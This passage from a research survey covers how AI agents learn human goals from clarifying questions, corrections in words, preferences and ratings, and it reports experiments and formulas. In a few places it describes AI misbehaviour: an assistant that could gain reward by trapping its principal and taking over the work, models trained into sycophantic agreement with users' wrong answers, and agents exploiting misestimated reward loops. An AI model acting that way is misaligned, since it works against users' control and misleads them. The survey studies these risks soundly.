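They warn that the change could be dangerous because an assistant may now gain by keeping the principal from acting and doing the work itself. Suppose ten blocks remain and the principal would place all of them correctly. If the assistant traps the principal in a corner and places eight of the blocks, the shared reward falls from 10 to 8, but the assistant's own reward rises from 0 to 8. The scores don't suggest that the PPO assistants did this, since the principal was about as active as before. But these assistants could barely build,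 and a more capable one would have more to gain from getting in the way.

The shared reward removes this incentive but still doesn't depend on who does the work. An assistant loses no reward if it takes over building a house from an owner who was enjoying the work. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring the goal and aims to leave people with more choices. Its coding assistant trains on easily predicted text, such as boilerplate, and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

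### Assistance games in conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach could be used to train chatbots. The actions would be messages, and the goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another, given the task description, would judge whether the conversation had accomplished the task. As in other assistance games, fooling the simulated user wouldn't earn a high reward.

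Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, built something close to this for image requests. They split a detailed description of an image into separate details, hide some of them, and turn the rest into a short request. The simulated user knows the whole description but answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant then writes its own full description $y$ and receives the reward

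$$u(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i},$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the importance of detail $i$, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the description contains it and 0 otherwise. Training improved the assistant's questions, and the benefit carried over to a study with 76 people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns more generally that an assistant trained with a role-playing language model may fit a narrow range of conversations and do poorly with real people.

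An assistant can also make these decisions without being trained to. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that existing solvers for assistance games, including Laidlaw and colleagues', can't handle goals and actions in natural language. Their method has a language model write down a few hypotheses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve the assistant's next action. The assistant asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

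In these tests, the assistant asks all its questions before it starts, then does all the physical work itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leave to future work any setting in which the user also acts, so their method doesn't yet address the problem of the Minecraft assistant, which has to learn from someone who is busy building.

The method accounts for the fact that a user may correct a mistake without being asked. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the user wants non-dairy milk, a right result is worth 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1. If the first attempt is final, acting without asking is worth 0.7 and asking first is worth 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong attempt and it does no other harm, acting without asking is worth $1 - 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.97$, because the user has to correct the assistant only 30% of the time. In a question-answering test with a small language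 model, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant was the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers.

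## Training an agent to use corrections in words

A correction in words is easier to give than a precise instruction, and unlike a demonstration, it doesn't require the speaker to be able to do the task. For example, someone who asks a friend to hang a picture rarely describes the exact spot in advance. The friend holds the picture against the wall, and the person says "a bit higher" or "no, the other wall". But a listener can't follow "a bit higher" without having seen where the picture was.

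An agent therefore has to interpret the words together with its own past behavior. If $\tau$ is its last attempt and $c$ the correction that followed, the belief update becomes

$$b'(g) \propto b(g)\, P(c \mid \tau, g),$$

whereas the probability of an opening instruction doesn't depend on any attempt. Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, show how much a single correction can convey this way. Suppose a robot has wiped something off a table and hears "no, wipe almonds gently". If the speaker is truthful and relevant, the robot can conclude that it has just wiped almonds, that it wasn't gentle, and that almonds need gentle wiping.

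A correction can also omit the parts of the original instruction that still apply. In an example from *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (2022), a robot told to grasp the cube picks a red one and receives the correction "actually, the green". The robot should now grasp the green cube, even though the correction mentions neither grasping nor a cube.

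People can also correct an agent without words, for instance by removing a block it misplaced in Minecraft. Words can convey more, but the agent has to learn how they relate to what it did.

### Practice on the agent's own mistakes

In *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning*, Co-Reyes, Gupta and colleagues (2018) used meta-training to teach agents to use corrections in words. In the first of two simulated tasks, the agent moves through a six-room building to carry out an instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square". It can't see through closed doors, so it doesn't know which rooms hold the triangle and the square. The task has five subgoals: enter the first room, pick up the object, leave, enter the second room and reach the square. After each attempt, a program names the first subgoal the agent missed, for example "enter the blue room", and the agent starts again.

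In the second task, a gripper has to push a block to an exact spot, but the instruction only specifies which other block the spot is close to. Corrections include "Move a little left" and "Touch the red block". A hand-written grammar generates the sentences for both tasks.

The agent's network has three modules. The instruction module turns the instruction into a vector. The correction module does the same for each earlier attempt $\tau_i$ together with the correction $c_i$ that followed it, and then averages the results:

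$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tau_i, c_i).$$

The network combines each pair before averaging, so a correction such as "a little left" stays linked to the attempt it was about. The policy module chooses an action based on the two vectors and the current observation.

For every training task, Co-Reyes and colleagues first trained an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The agent then attempted the task, and the expert labeled every situation the agent reached with the best action there. The program issued a correction, the agent tried again with the correction as input, and the expert labeled the new attempt as well. This continued for up to five corrections. They then trained the agent's network to predict the expert's labels and repeated the cycle with the updated network. The method is a version of DAgger, an imitation technique that collects labels in the situations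 the learner reaches. Training only on the experts' own runs would give the network few examples of correcting mistakes.

Training took 51,000 corrections for the rooms and 33,750 for the blocks, so a program had to supply them. In new tasks, the agent gets only the instruction and the corrections. The results are completion rates, not the share of tasks solved. For the rooms, they measure the share of the five subgoals achieved, and for the blocks, the share of the distance to the target that the block covered.

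| What the agent receives | Rooms | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 6.6% | 65% |
| 1 correction | 46% | 80% |
| 2 corrections | 65% | 84% |
| 3 corrections | 73% | 85% |
| 4 corrections | 77% | 88% |
| 5 corrections | 82% | 90% |
| 10 corrections | 86% | 95% |
| Separate agent with all the missing information from the start | 73% | 96% |

A network trained on instructions alone scored 7.5% and 64%, about the same as this agent before its first correction. In the rooms, four corrections helped more than a complete list of subgoals at the start, perhaps because each correction came when the agent needed it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a new task's reward took more than 1,000 attempts to reach similar levels.

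The results are weaker evidence that the agent interprets words in light of its behavior. When Co-Reyes and colleagues removed the past attempts from the input and kept only the corrections, completion in the rooms after five corrections fell 5 percentage points, to 77%. "Enter the blue room" is an instruction for the next step and means the same thing whatever the agent did before. Showing the agent only the latest correction reduced completion more, to 63%, because the agent tended to forget what it had already achieved.

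The correction "You are in the wrong room" does depend on the attempt. With such corrections, completion rose only from 7.3% after one correction to 9% after five. They carry little information, but an agent that ruled out the rejected rooms could probably have done better, since reaching the first room already counts as 20% completion. Past attempts should matter more for corrections like "a little left", but the researchers removed past attempts only in the room tasks.

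### A teacher with the answer in hand

A language model can interpret "enter the blue room", but it may still not make good use of a correction. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) presents reinforcement learning with language feedback (RL2F), a method developed at Google DeepMind to train models to use corrections better.

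The method turns a math problem into a conversation between a student and a teacher. Both can be the same model, but the teacher also sees private information, such as the reference solution. The student answers, and a program checks the answer. If it is correct, the student gets a reward of 1 and the conversation ends. Otherwise, the teacher explains what went wrong without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. If the student runs out of turns, the reward is 0. Training adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely. At test time, the student learns from the teacher in context.

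The teacher doesn't have to be better at math than the student, because mistakes are easier to spot with the solution at hand. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, found that using a stronger teacher model during training made little difference, while using one at test time helped more.

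If the teacher revealed the answer, the student would only have to copy it. Klissarov and colleagues therefore searched the teacher's messages for the solution and had a language model judge whether any message gave it away. These checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. They don't measure how much of the problem a hint solves for the student, though, and some hints solve a lot of it. In one published conversation, the teacher tells the student exactly which term doesn't belong in its equation.

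The researchers first tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, all from 2025, without extra training. All left many hard problems unsolved after several rounds of hints. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on math conversations and tested it on HardMath2, a set of difficult applied mathematics problems. Over several turns, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training that rewarded only the first answer did little to improve how the model used hints.

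The skill also carried over to other subjects:

| Test | Before training | Trained on first answers | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI), with a teacher | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces), with a teacher | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Language puzzles (Linguini), with a teacher | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Average of ten interactive tasks, no teacher | 46.9 | 46.5 | 51.7 |

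On the tasks with a teacher, most of the average gain comes from the language puzzles. The ten tasks without a teacher include Wordle, poker and finding a way through a maze, and RL2F gave the best result in seven of the ten.

Klissarov and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing sample conversations. The untrained model often gives the same wrong answer again after a precise hint, and in one case it eventually repeats the answer without any reasoning. The trained model works through the hint and changes its approach. The researchers compare only a few conversations and don't report how often each model repeats itself. However, *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that language models resist feedback. Its experiments ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations.

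The researchers also trained the student to predict the teacher's messages without seeing the solution. The student could then criticize and revise its own answers at test time, and it did even better this way than with hints from a teacher who knew the solution.

### Using a hint and knowing what someone wants

An RL2F student starts with a known goal, to answer the problem correctly, but needs help reaching it. The training therefore rewards it for using hints well, but gives it no practice in working out what a particular teacher wants. A model can also learn from feedback without a person involved. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on repeated attempts at games such as Minesweeper, with only the game's responses as feedback, and the model got better at learning games it had never seen.

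Klissarov and colleagues' own introductory example requires the other skill. A user gets a long explanation and replies "be concise". One leading model shortens the explanation. Another promises to keep its responses concise from now on but leaves the explanation as it is. Both models understood the words, but only the first worked out what the user evidently wanted. A program that checks answers to math problems can't distinguish the two replies. Of the ten interactive tasks, the one that comes closest to testing this skill requires the model to elicit a user's preferences. RL2F raised the score on that task from 29.3 to 32.5.

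Cook and colleagues tested a case in between, with a simulated user who reveals a problem piece by piece. Their student trained only on complete math problems, but its success rate on the piecemeal ones rose from 62.7% to 69.9%. In another version, they first replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions and trained it on the resulting conversations. After further reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification. But the simulated user supplies the next piece whatever the student does, and success still means giving a correct answer. Cook and colleagues leave open-ended tasks and changing goals to future work.

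Real users often correct a reply because of what they personally want. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected corrections from real conversations and had a language model sort them. The model classified only 47.9% as useful for everyone who might ask the same question. The rest included personal wishes, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe to be made vegan. Training a model on such personal corrections requires either a simulated user with hidden preferences, as in the image-description task of Pranav M R and colleagues, or a real person's judgment.

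A language model used as the judge instead can fail to prefer answers that feedback has corrected. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers, had models revise them with and without feedback, and selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error. When a large model had written the revisions, the judge preferred the fixed version just 54.6% of the time. Training with such a judge would often fail to reward a model for using the user's feedback.

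The student in RL2F also gets little practice in rejecting bad advice, because its teacher knows the solution, just as the expert bot in the sphere world knew the order. Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a model trained on arithmetic conversations in which it confirmed users' correct answers learned to confirm incorrect ones too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that in assistants that remember earlier conversations, the mechanism that lets users correct the assistant's mistakes also leads the assistant to adopt the users' mistakes.

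### When "not that one" fits several goals

Even a truthful correction can be consistent with several goals. For example, someone asks a household robot for a mug, and the shelf holds a large blue mug, a small blue one, a large white one and a small white one. The robot brings the large blue mug, and the person says "not that one". The example assumes that the six wishes in the table were equally likely beforehand and that the person objects to every wrong mug and no others.

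| What the person wants | Small blue | Large white | Small white | Probability after "not that one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mug | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| A blue mug | yes | no | no | 0 |
| A large mug | no | yes | no | 0 |
| A white mug | no | yes | yes | 1/3 |
| A small mug | yes | no | yes | 1/3 |
| Any mug but the large blue one, which is a guest's | yes | yes | yes | 1/3 |

The best choice now is the small white mug, which suits all three remaining wishes. The person takes it and the task succeeds, but the robot learns nothing from this, because the person would have taken the mug in all three cases. If the small white mug is in the dishwasher the next day, the robot has to choose between the large white mug and the small blue one, and either choice has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

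If the robot had tried the small blue mug on the first day, the person's objection would have shown that they wanted a white one. An agent rewarded in training only for finishing the current task has no reason to take that risk.

Appelgren and Lascarides' agent faces the same ambiguity when it learns rules. Suppose it handles a red square slowly and hears "no, do it quickly". The rule could apply to red things, to squares or only to red squares. The agent assigns each possibility a probability and adjusts these probabilities as it hears more feedback. If it later handles a red circle slowly and hears "yes", the rule probably doesn't apply to all red things.

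An agent's question can also affect how informative the person's next correction is. In *Interactive Visual Grounding of Referring Expressions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot asked people questions such as "do you mean this apple on the bottom right?" About 79% of their corrections mirrored the question, as in "no, the apple on the top left". A robot that asks about "the large mug" may therefore be more likely to get a correction about size, even if the person cares more about color.

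The agent can also put its guess into words. In *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the artificial learner restates the goal it has inferred, and its teacher says whether that is right. In the mug example, asking "would you like a white one?" could resolve the ambiguity that would remain if the agent handed over the small white mug.

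### People correcting robots

In *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control*, Liang, Xia and colleagues (2024) had 35 non-experts teach simulated robots tasks by typing instructions and corrections in their own words. A language model turned each message into code for the robot, and the user decided whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 299 successful conversations, including the users' messages. At each step, the fine-tuned model generated eight possible continuations of the conversation and took its next step from the one that reached success soonest.

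On new tasks, the success rate rose from 39.4% to 66.3%, and the average number of user messages in successful conversations fell from 2.4 to 1.9. As with RL2F, practice at getting the first answer right was a poor substitute for practice with corrections. Another version, trained to go straight to the final code, solved more tasks after the first message (41.7% against 34.8%), but only 17.8% after two or more messages, compared with 31.5% for the version trained on whole conversations.

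The users decided what counted as success, but the researchers had assigned them the tasks. Liang and colleagues note that "move a bit to the left" can mean different things to different people. But at test time their model treated every user as one of the most successful users, so the study doesn't show whether the model can learn what a particular person means. *No, to the Right* (2023) reports a similar problem with "rotate" and "tilt", which some people used from their own point of view and others from the robot's.

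A robot policy that hasn't trained on corrections can't use some of them. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) turned sentences such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into brief adjustments to a robot's movements. After they moved a real robot's base, one sentence per run raised its success with familiar objects from 10 of 30 trials to all 30 in each of two conditions. The researchers wrote these corrections themselves. In simulation, over 70% of the instructions that robots failed involved a wrong target or plan, and a correction such as "the other bowl" can't be turned into an adjustment to the movement.

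A user can correct a robot with a new instruction, but the robot may be unable to follow it halfway through a task. In *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a language model watches the robot and rewrites its instruction when, for example, the user says "the milk, not the butter". When a policy received the corrected instruction after starting the wrong task, it completed the right one in only 7% of episodes, because it had never trained on half-finished wrong tasks. When the robot first retraced its movements, it completed 91% to 100% of misheard or changed requests. The language model already had the user's goal, so the experiment tests how well a robot can act on a correction but not whether it can infer the goal.

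A correction is more useful if the robot remembers it. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a robot's program, revise it after each correction and save the lesson as a rule for later tasks. In a study with six people, the average number of corrections per trial fell from 4.67 to 0.83 when the robot could use rules from a related task. Advice such as "grasp the cup from the top" is easy to reuse. But if a person rejected a mug by saying "not that one", the system would have to decide whether they objected to its color, its size or its owner before it could save a rule.

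## Training an agent to use scores and preferences

People can often tell whether an attempt was good without knowing how to improve it. Someone who can't cook can still say which of two soups tastes better. A thumbs-up, a mark out of ten and a choice between two attempts are all *evaluative feedback*, which indicates how good the behavior was but doesn't show what to do instead. It takes less effort to give than a demonstration or a correction in words, but each answer gives the agent little information, and the agent has to know what the person was judging.

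### How much one answer can tell the agent

Suppose a person has one of 64 equally likely goals and answers yes-or-no questions without mistakes. The best question splits the remaining goals in half, so six answers are enough, because $2^6 = 64$. A preference between two attempts gives as much information if one attempt is better under half of the remaining goals and the other is better under the rest. If the agent instead asks the person to approve one goal at a time, each "no" rules out only that goal, and the agent may need 63 answers. A mark out of ten could give up to $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ times as much information as a yes or no, but only if the person used all ten marks equally often and consistently.

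Mistakes make answers much less informative. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, it carries on average at most

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the content of a perfect yes or no. For $p = 0.2$ this is 0.278, so 64 goals call for about $6/0.278 \approx 22$ answers instead of six. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, also work out the cost of being confident in the result. For finding a place in an ordered list, their formula gives about 28 answers if the result may be wrong one time in twenty. The formula is exact only for very long lists, so this is a rough figure. Simply repeating the questions is less efficient. An agent that asks each of the six questions five times and goes with the majority uses 30 answers and still ends up with the wrong goal 30% of the time.

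### Choosing comparisons when some answers are wrong

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an early agent based on this idea in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*. They trained a policy on many simulated movement tasks, such as running in a particular direction, and gave it a vector that represented the goal. They also trained a network to predict which of two attempts someone with a given goal would prefer. At test time, the weights stay fixed. The agent samples a pool of candidate goals, shows the person pairs of attempts, asks which they prefer, and chooses the candidate that conflicts with the fewest of the person's answers.

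The agent chooses pairs by counting, for each candidate goal, the patterns of mistakes that would leave it possible. With ten questions and at most two wrong answers, every candidate starts with $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ patterns. After the first answer, a candidate that fits it keeps 46 patterns and one that contradicts it keeps 10, so a single contradiction counts against a candidate but doesn't eliminate it. The agent picks the pair that would remove the most patterns if the person gave the less informative answer. In the worst case, each answer removes at most half of the remaining patterns, so ten answers can guarantee the right choice among at most $2^{10}/56 \approx 18$ candidates.

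In the tests, a simulated person answered ten questions and was wrong 20% of the time, so more than two answers were wrong in about a third of cases. The agent performed worse than it did with error-free answers. An agent that discarded a goal after one contradiction did equally well when all answers were right, but its performance fell much further when some were wrong. Both agents did better than a network trained to infer the goal directly from the comparisons. Ren and colleagues also ran three tasks with human answers, of which 6.2% were wrong. The participants were assigned a goal and compared attempts shown as simple two-dimensional drawings, which is easier than most judgments about a robot.

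### From a set of comparisons to a policy

Most work on preferences assumes that people make more mistakes when two attempts are nearly equally good. The *Bradley–Terry model* expresses this as

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid g) = \sigma\bigl(R(\tau_1; g) - R(\tau_2; g)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $R(\tau; g)$ is the total reward of attempt $\tau$ under goal $g$. In the fruit game, suppose one attempt collects a lemon and another collects a plum. Their rewards differ by 2, and $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. If the person prefers the first attempt, the belief in lemons therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.88, as much as after two steps toward the lemons in the earlier example.

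An agent that learns from preferences in context receives a set $D$ of such comparisons as input. With its weights fixed, it outputs either a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, D)$ or a reward estimate $r_\theta(s, a \mid D)$. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of agent on comparisons alone, while the existing methods they compare with also need rewards.

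In the first kind of task, each comparison concerns two possible actions in the same state. If $a^+$ is the preferred action and $a^-$ the other, training maximizes the sum over all comparisons of

$$\log \sigma\Bigl(\beta\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s, D) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(a^- \mid s, D)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. The factor $\lambda$, which is below 1, makes it more worthwhile to raise the probability of the preferred action than to lower that of the other. In the second kind of task, each comparison concerns two whole attempts. There the network first learns a reward estimate that ranks the attempts correctly, and a second network learns a policy from the estimated rewards.

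The main test of goal inference was DarkRoom, a grid of 100 squares with a hidden target square. The agents trained on 80 targets and were tested on 20 new ones. A program generated comparisons from the true reward, with some randomness, and the agents that learned from these comparisons never saw the reward. An agent trained with rewards and with labels for the best actions did best overall. The agents that learned from comparisons of actions matched its performance when the recorded attempts in the input were high-quality.

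In the second test, a robot arm reaches for a point in space. Surprisingly, with comparisons of actions, the new method beat the agent that had seen rewards. But the arm's observations include the target's position, so this result is little evidence that the method can infer a hidden goal. The method did worse with comparisons of whole attempts, but still better than an agent trained from scratch for 1,000 episodes.

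Dong and colleagues state that their agents need at most three recorded attempts in a new task. In the first kind of task, though, a recording contains a comparison for every step, up to 100 in DarkRoom. In the second kind, the input contains one comparison between two attempts. A single comparison carries at most one bit, and picking out one of 100 squares takes 6.6 bits. The agent can still learn more about the target from the attempts themselves, because the policies that produced them already moved partly toward it. The input is partly a demonstration, so success in DarkRoom doesn't establish that the agent learned from the preferences.

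Training also took 400,000 comparisons between whole attempts in DarkRoom, and up to 8 million between actions, far more than people could supply. Dong and colleagues suggest that language models could provide them. In a small trial, GPT-4.1 was told the target and could run code, and it labeled all 100 pairs correctly.

### Whether the network reads the labels

A direct way to test whether an agent uses preferences is to reverse them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Context Is Not Enough* with *reward models*, networks that score a chatbot's possible replies. The models received a simulated user's earlier choices between replies and had to predict which of two new replies that user would prefer. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the earlier choices, 85.95% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same, although the input now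 described a user with opposite tastes.

The models used the earlier choices. When one model was given them, its accuracy on its training data rose from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons from the same dataset was only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing a user by the questions they had asked.

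Their remedy stores the preferences in a temporary, user-specific copy of some of the weights. For each earlier choice, the method makes the update

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top,$$

where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, $v$ is a direction associated with high scores, and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the labels can no longer go unused. With this method, reversing the preferences changed 77.81% of the predictions.

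| How the model uses earlier choices | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use them | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Reads them in its input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tunes a few weights for each user | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Stores them in temporary weights | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

These accuracies are for a language model with half a billion parameters, and a model twice that size gave similar results. Much larger models may use the labels better. Still, the experiment shows that training on comparisons doesn't reliably teach a network to identify which reply the user chose, even when the input contains that information.

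### Strength of preference and response times

A new person whose preferences differ from those in training poses another difficulty. If someone always picks the option they like better, their choices show which option they prefer but not how strongly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger preference makes a person's choices more consistent, but a network may not infer that strength correctly for an unfamiliar person.

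*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) analyzes a one-layer network. Each pair of options has a list of feature differences $\phi$, which a person with preferences $\theta$ values at $v = \phi^\top\theta$. If a choice counts as $+1$ or $-1$, its average is $\tanh(v/2)$, which flattens out as $v$ grows. The network averages the choices, weighted by the features, and applies a fixed matrix learned in training. To be right for everybody, the matrix would have to undo the flattening for every possible $\theta$, which a fixed matrix generally can't do.

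The time people take to choose supplies the missing information, because close decisions tend to take longer. Sun and colleagues use a standard model from psychology in which evidence for the two options drifts at speed $v$, with random noise, until it reaches one of two limits. If $z$ is the choice and $t$ the response time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

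| True strength $v$ | Average choice | Average time | Strength from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 4 |

A learner tuned to people with strength 1 would multiply the average choice by about 2.16. For the second person, this gives an estimate of 2.1 instead of 4. When the options have several features, the same error can distort their estimated relative importance. For example, a strong preference for price can obscure a mild one for color.

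Sun and colleagues call adaptation from binary choices alone fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only this kind of network. With enough choices, a learner could in principle estimate how often the person makes each choice, undo the flattening, and recover the strength. Sun and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with and without response times. Their results suggest that the problem also affects an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

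| Test | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people like those in training | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated people with different preferences | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, people like those in training | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real food choices, people held out of training | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data came from 42 people choosing between pairs of snacks, and the accuracies in the table are for 16 examples per prediction. With four examples, response times improved accuracy for the held-out people by only 2.4 percentage points. The theory also averages choices and times over several people with the same preferences, which an agent serving one person can't do. Outside a laboratory, a slow answer may mean only that the person was reading a long reply or had stepped away.

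### What the person was judging

Every calculation so far has assumed that the agent knows what an answer refers to. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, depending on the participant's group, the dog took a bad route through the green squares, an acceptable detour or the best route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

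The first step of the detour received a median rating of +24 when it followed the bad route, −23.5 when it followed two earlier detours, and −18 when it followed the best route. All participants had the same goal and saw the same step, so many of them were evidently rating progress. An agent that took the ratings as judgments of the route itself would conclude that the first group wanted the detour and the others disliked it.

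MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback as an *advantage*, the amount by which an action is better than what the agent usually does. As the agent adopts a good action, the action's advantage falls to zero and the praise fades. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a related learner settles on a stable policy when trainers give this kind of feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a different method, Advise, which treats approval as a judgment that the action was right and assumes that the trainer is correct with a fixed probability.

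The choice of convention affected what a real robot learned. MacGlashan and colleagues compared their method with TAMER, which treats a rating as an estimate of how much reward an action deserves. They trained the robot with many rapid rewards to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single small reward. With TAMER, the robot then began to move forward, because the small reward had lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving. Their own method treats any praise as a reason to repeat the action, so it doesn't have this problem.

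An agent can also connect a rating with the wrong action because people take time to react. People react after about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and this robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had chosen 6 to 24 more actions by the time the rating arrived.

Preferences between attempts are also ambiguous. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that people compare the quality of the decisions and not only the reward collected. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two short clips in which the agent collects the same reward but heads toward the goal in only one. Most people would probably prefer that one, but a model based only on reward treats the clips as equal. Knox and colleagues find that interpreting preferences as if they depended only on reward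 often does little harm, because the best actions still get the highest scores. However, if estimation errors give a loop a positive total score, the agent can gain by going around it forever.

In context, the same misreading can move the agent's belief toward the wrong goal. Dong and colleagues' simulated person compares whole attempts by the reward collected, so in DarkRoom an attempt scores only if it reaches the target. Suppose neither attempt A nor attempt B reaches the target, but a real person prefers A because it got closer. If each attempt visited ten different squares, once each, an agent that has learned the simulated person's convention should raise the probability of each square on A's path from 1% to about 1.5%. The true target stays at 1%, so the agent now considers each of those ten wrong squares more likely than the right one.

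An agent can also misinterpret silence. Suppose it is 50% sure of its guess about the goal. One training partner praises 80% of right actions and never objects, while another objects to 80% of wrong actions and never praises. The table shows how likely the guess is to be right if the agent acts on it and hears nothing from each partner.

| Response | Partner who only praises | Person who only objects |
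|---|---|---|
| One silence | 17% | 83% |
| Three silences | 0.8% | 99.2% |

An agent trained with the first partner would therefore abandon a correct guess when working for the second person. If that person then objected to the new guess, the agent would receive a signal that never occurred in training. If the person had left the room, their silence would give no information about the guess.

One solution is to learn the person's convention along with the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SABL, that estimates how often a trainer gives explicit praise or punishment. An agent could learn to do this in context if its training partners followed different conventions. In the example, if half of the training partners only praised and half only objected, silence would leave the belief at 50% however long it lasted. After the first objection, the agent would know that this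 person only objects, and it could count silence as approval from then on.

Designers can also influence the convention people use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that training people and changing the interface can shift how they express preferences, even when the underlying reward stays the same. For instance, a household robot could tell its owner on the first day that it will take silence as approval.

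## Moving from training partners to real people

An agent learns what its training partner's behavior means, but the same behavior from a person may mean something else. Designers can try to reduce this problem by choosing partners that resemble people. They can also choose partners that differ widely from one another, so the agent has to adapt to whoever it is working with.

| Training partner | Example | How it differs from people |
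|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | The bot in the sphere world | Always knows the answer and never hesitates |
| Jointly trained partner | The principal in the fruit game | Develops private signals with its own assistant |
| Reward-maximizing model | A builder trained only to finish the house | Works much faster, using moves that people rarely choose |
| Imitation of people | A network trained on recorded players | Accumulates small errors and gets less done |
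| Imitation plus planning | The same network combined with a search | Keeps a realistic pace but reflects only the few people recorded |
| Language model playing a user | A simulated customer | Is too polite and reveals too much too early |

Scripted, jointly trained and reward-maximizing partners need no human data, so designers can generate as many episodes as they like. The other partners learn from recordings or text that people produced, which makes them more lifelike. They may still react differently from a real person when an unfamiliar assistant makes a mistake.

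### One recorded player in the sphere world

A member of the research team recorded the human demonstrations in the sphere world, doing each task alone and knowing the correct order. This person took a few seconds to get oriented and varied the route from one cycle to the next. With these recordings, the agent reached a cultural transmission score of 0.85 on the easiest held-out tasks.

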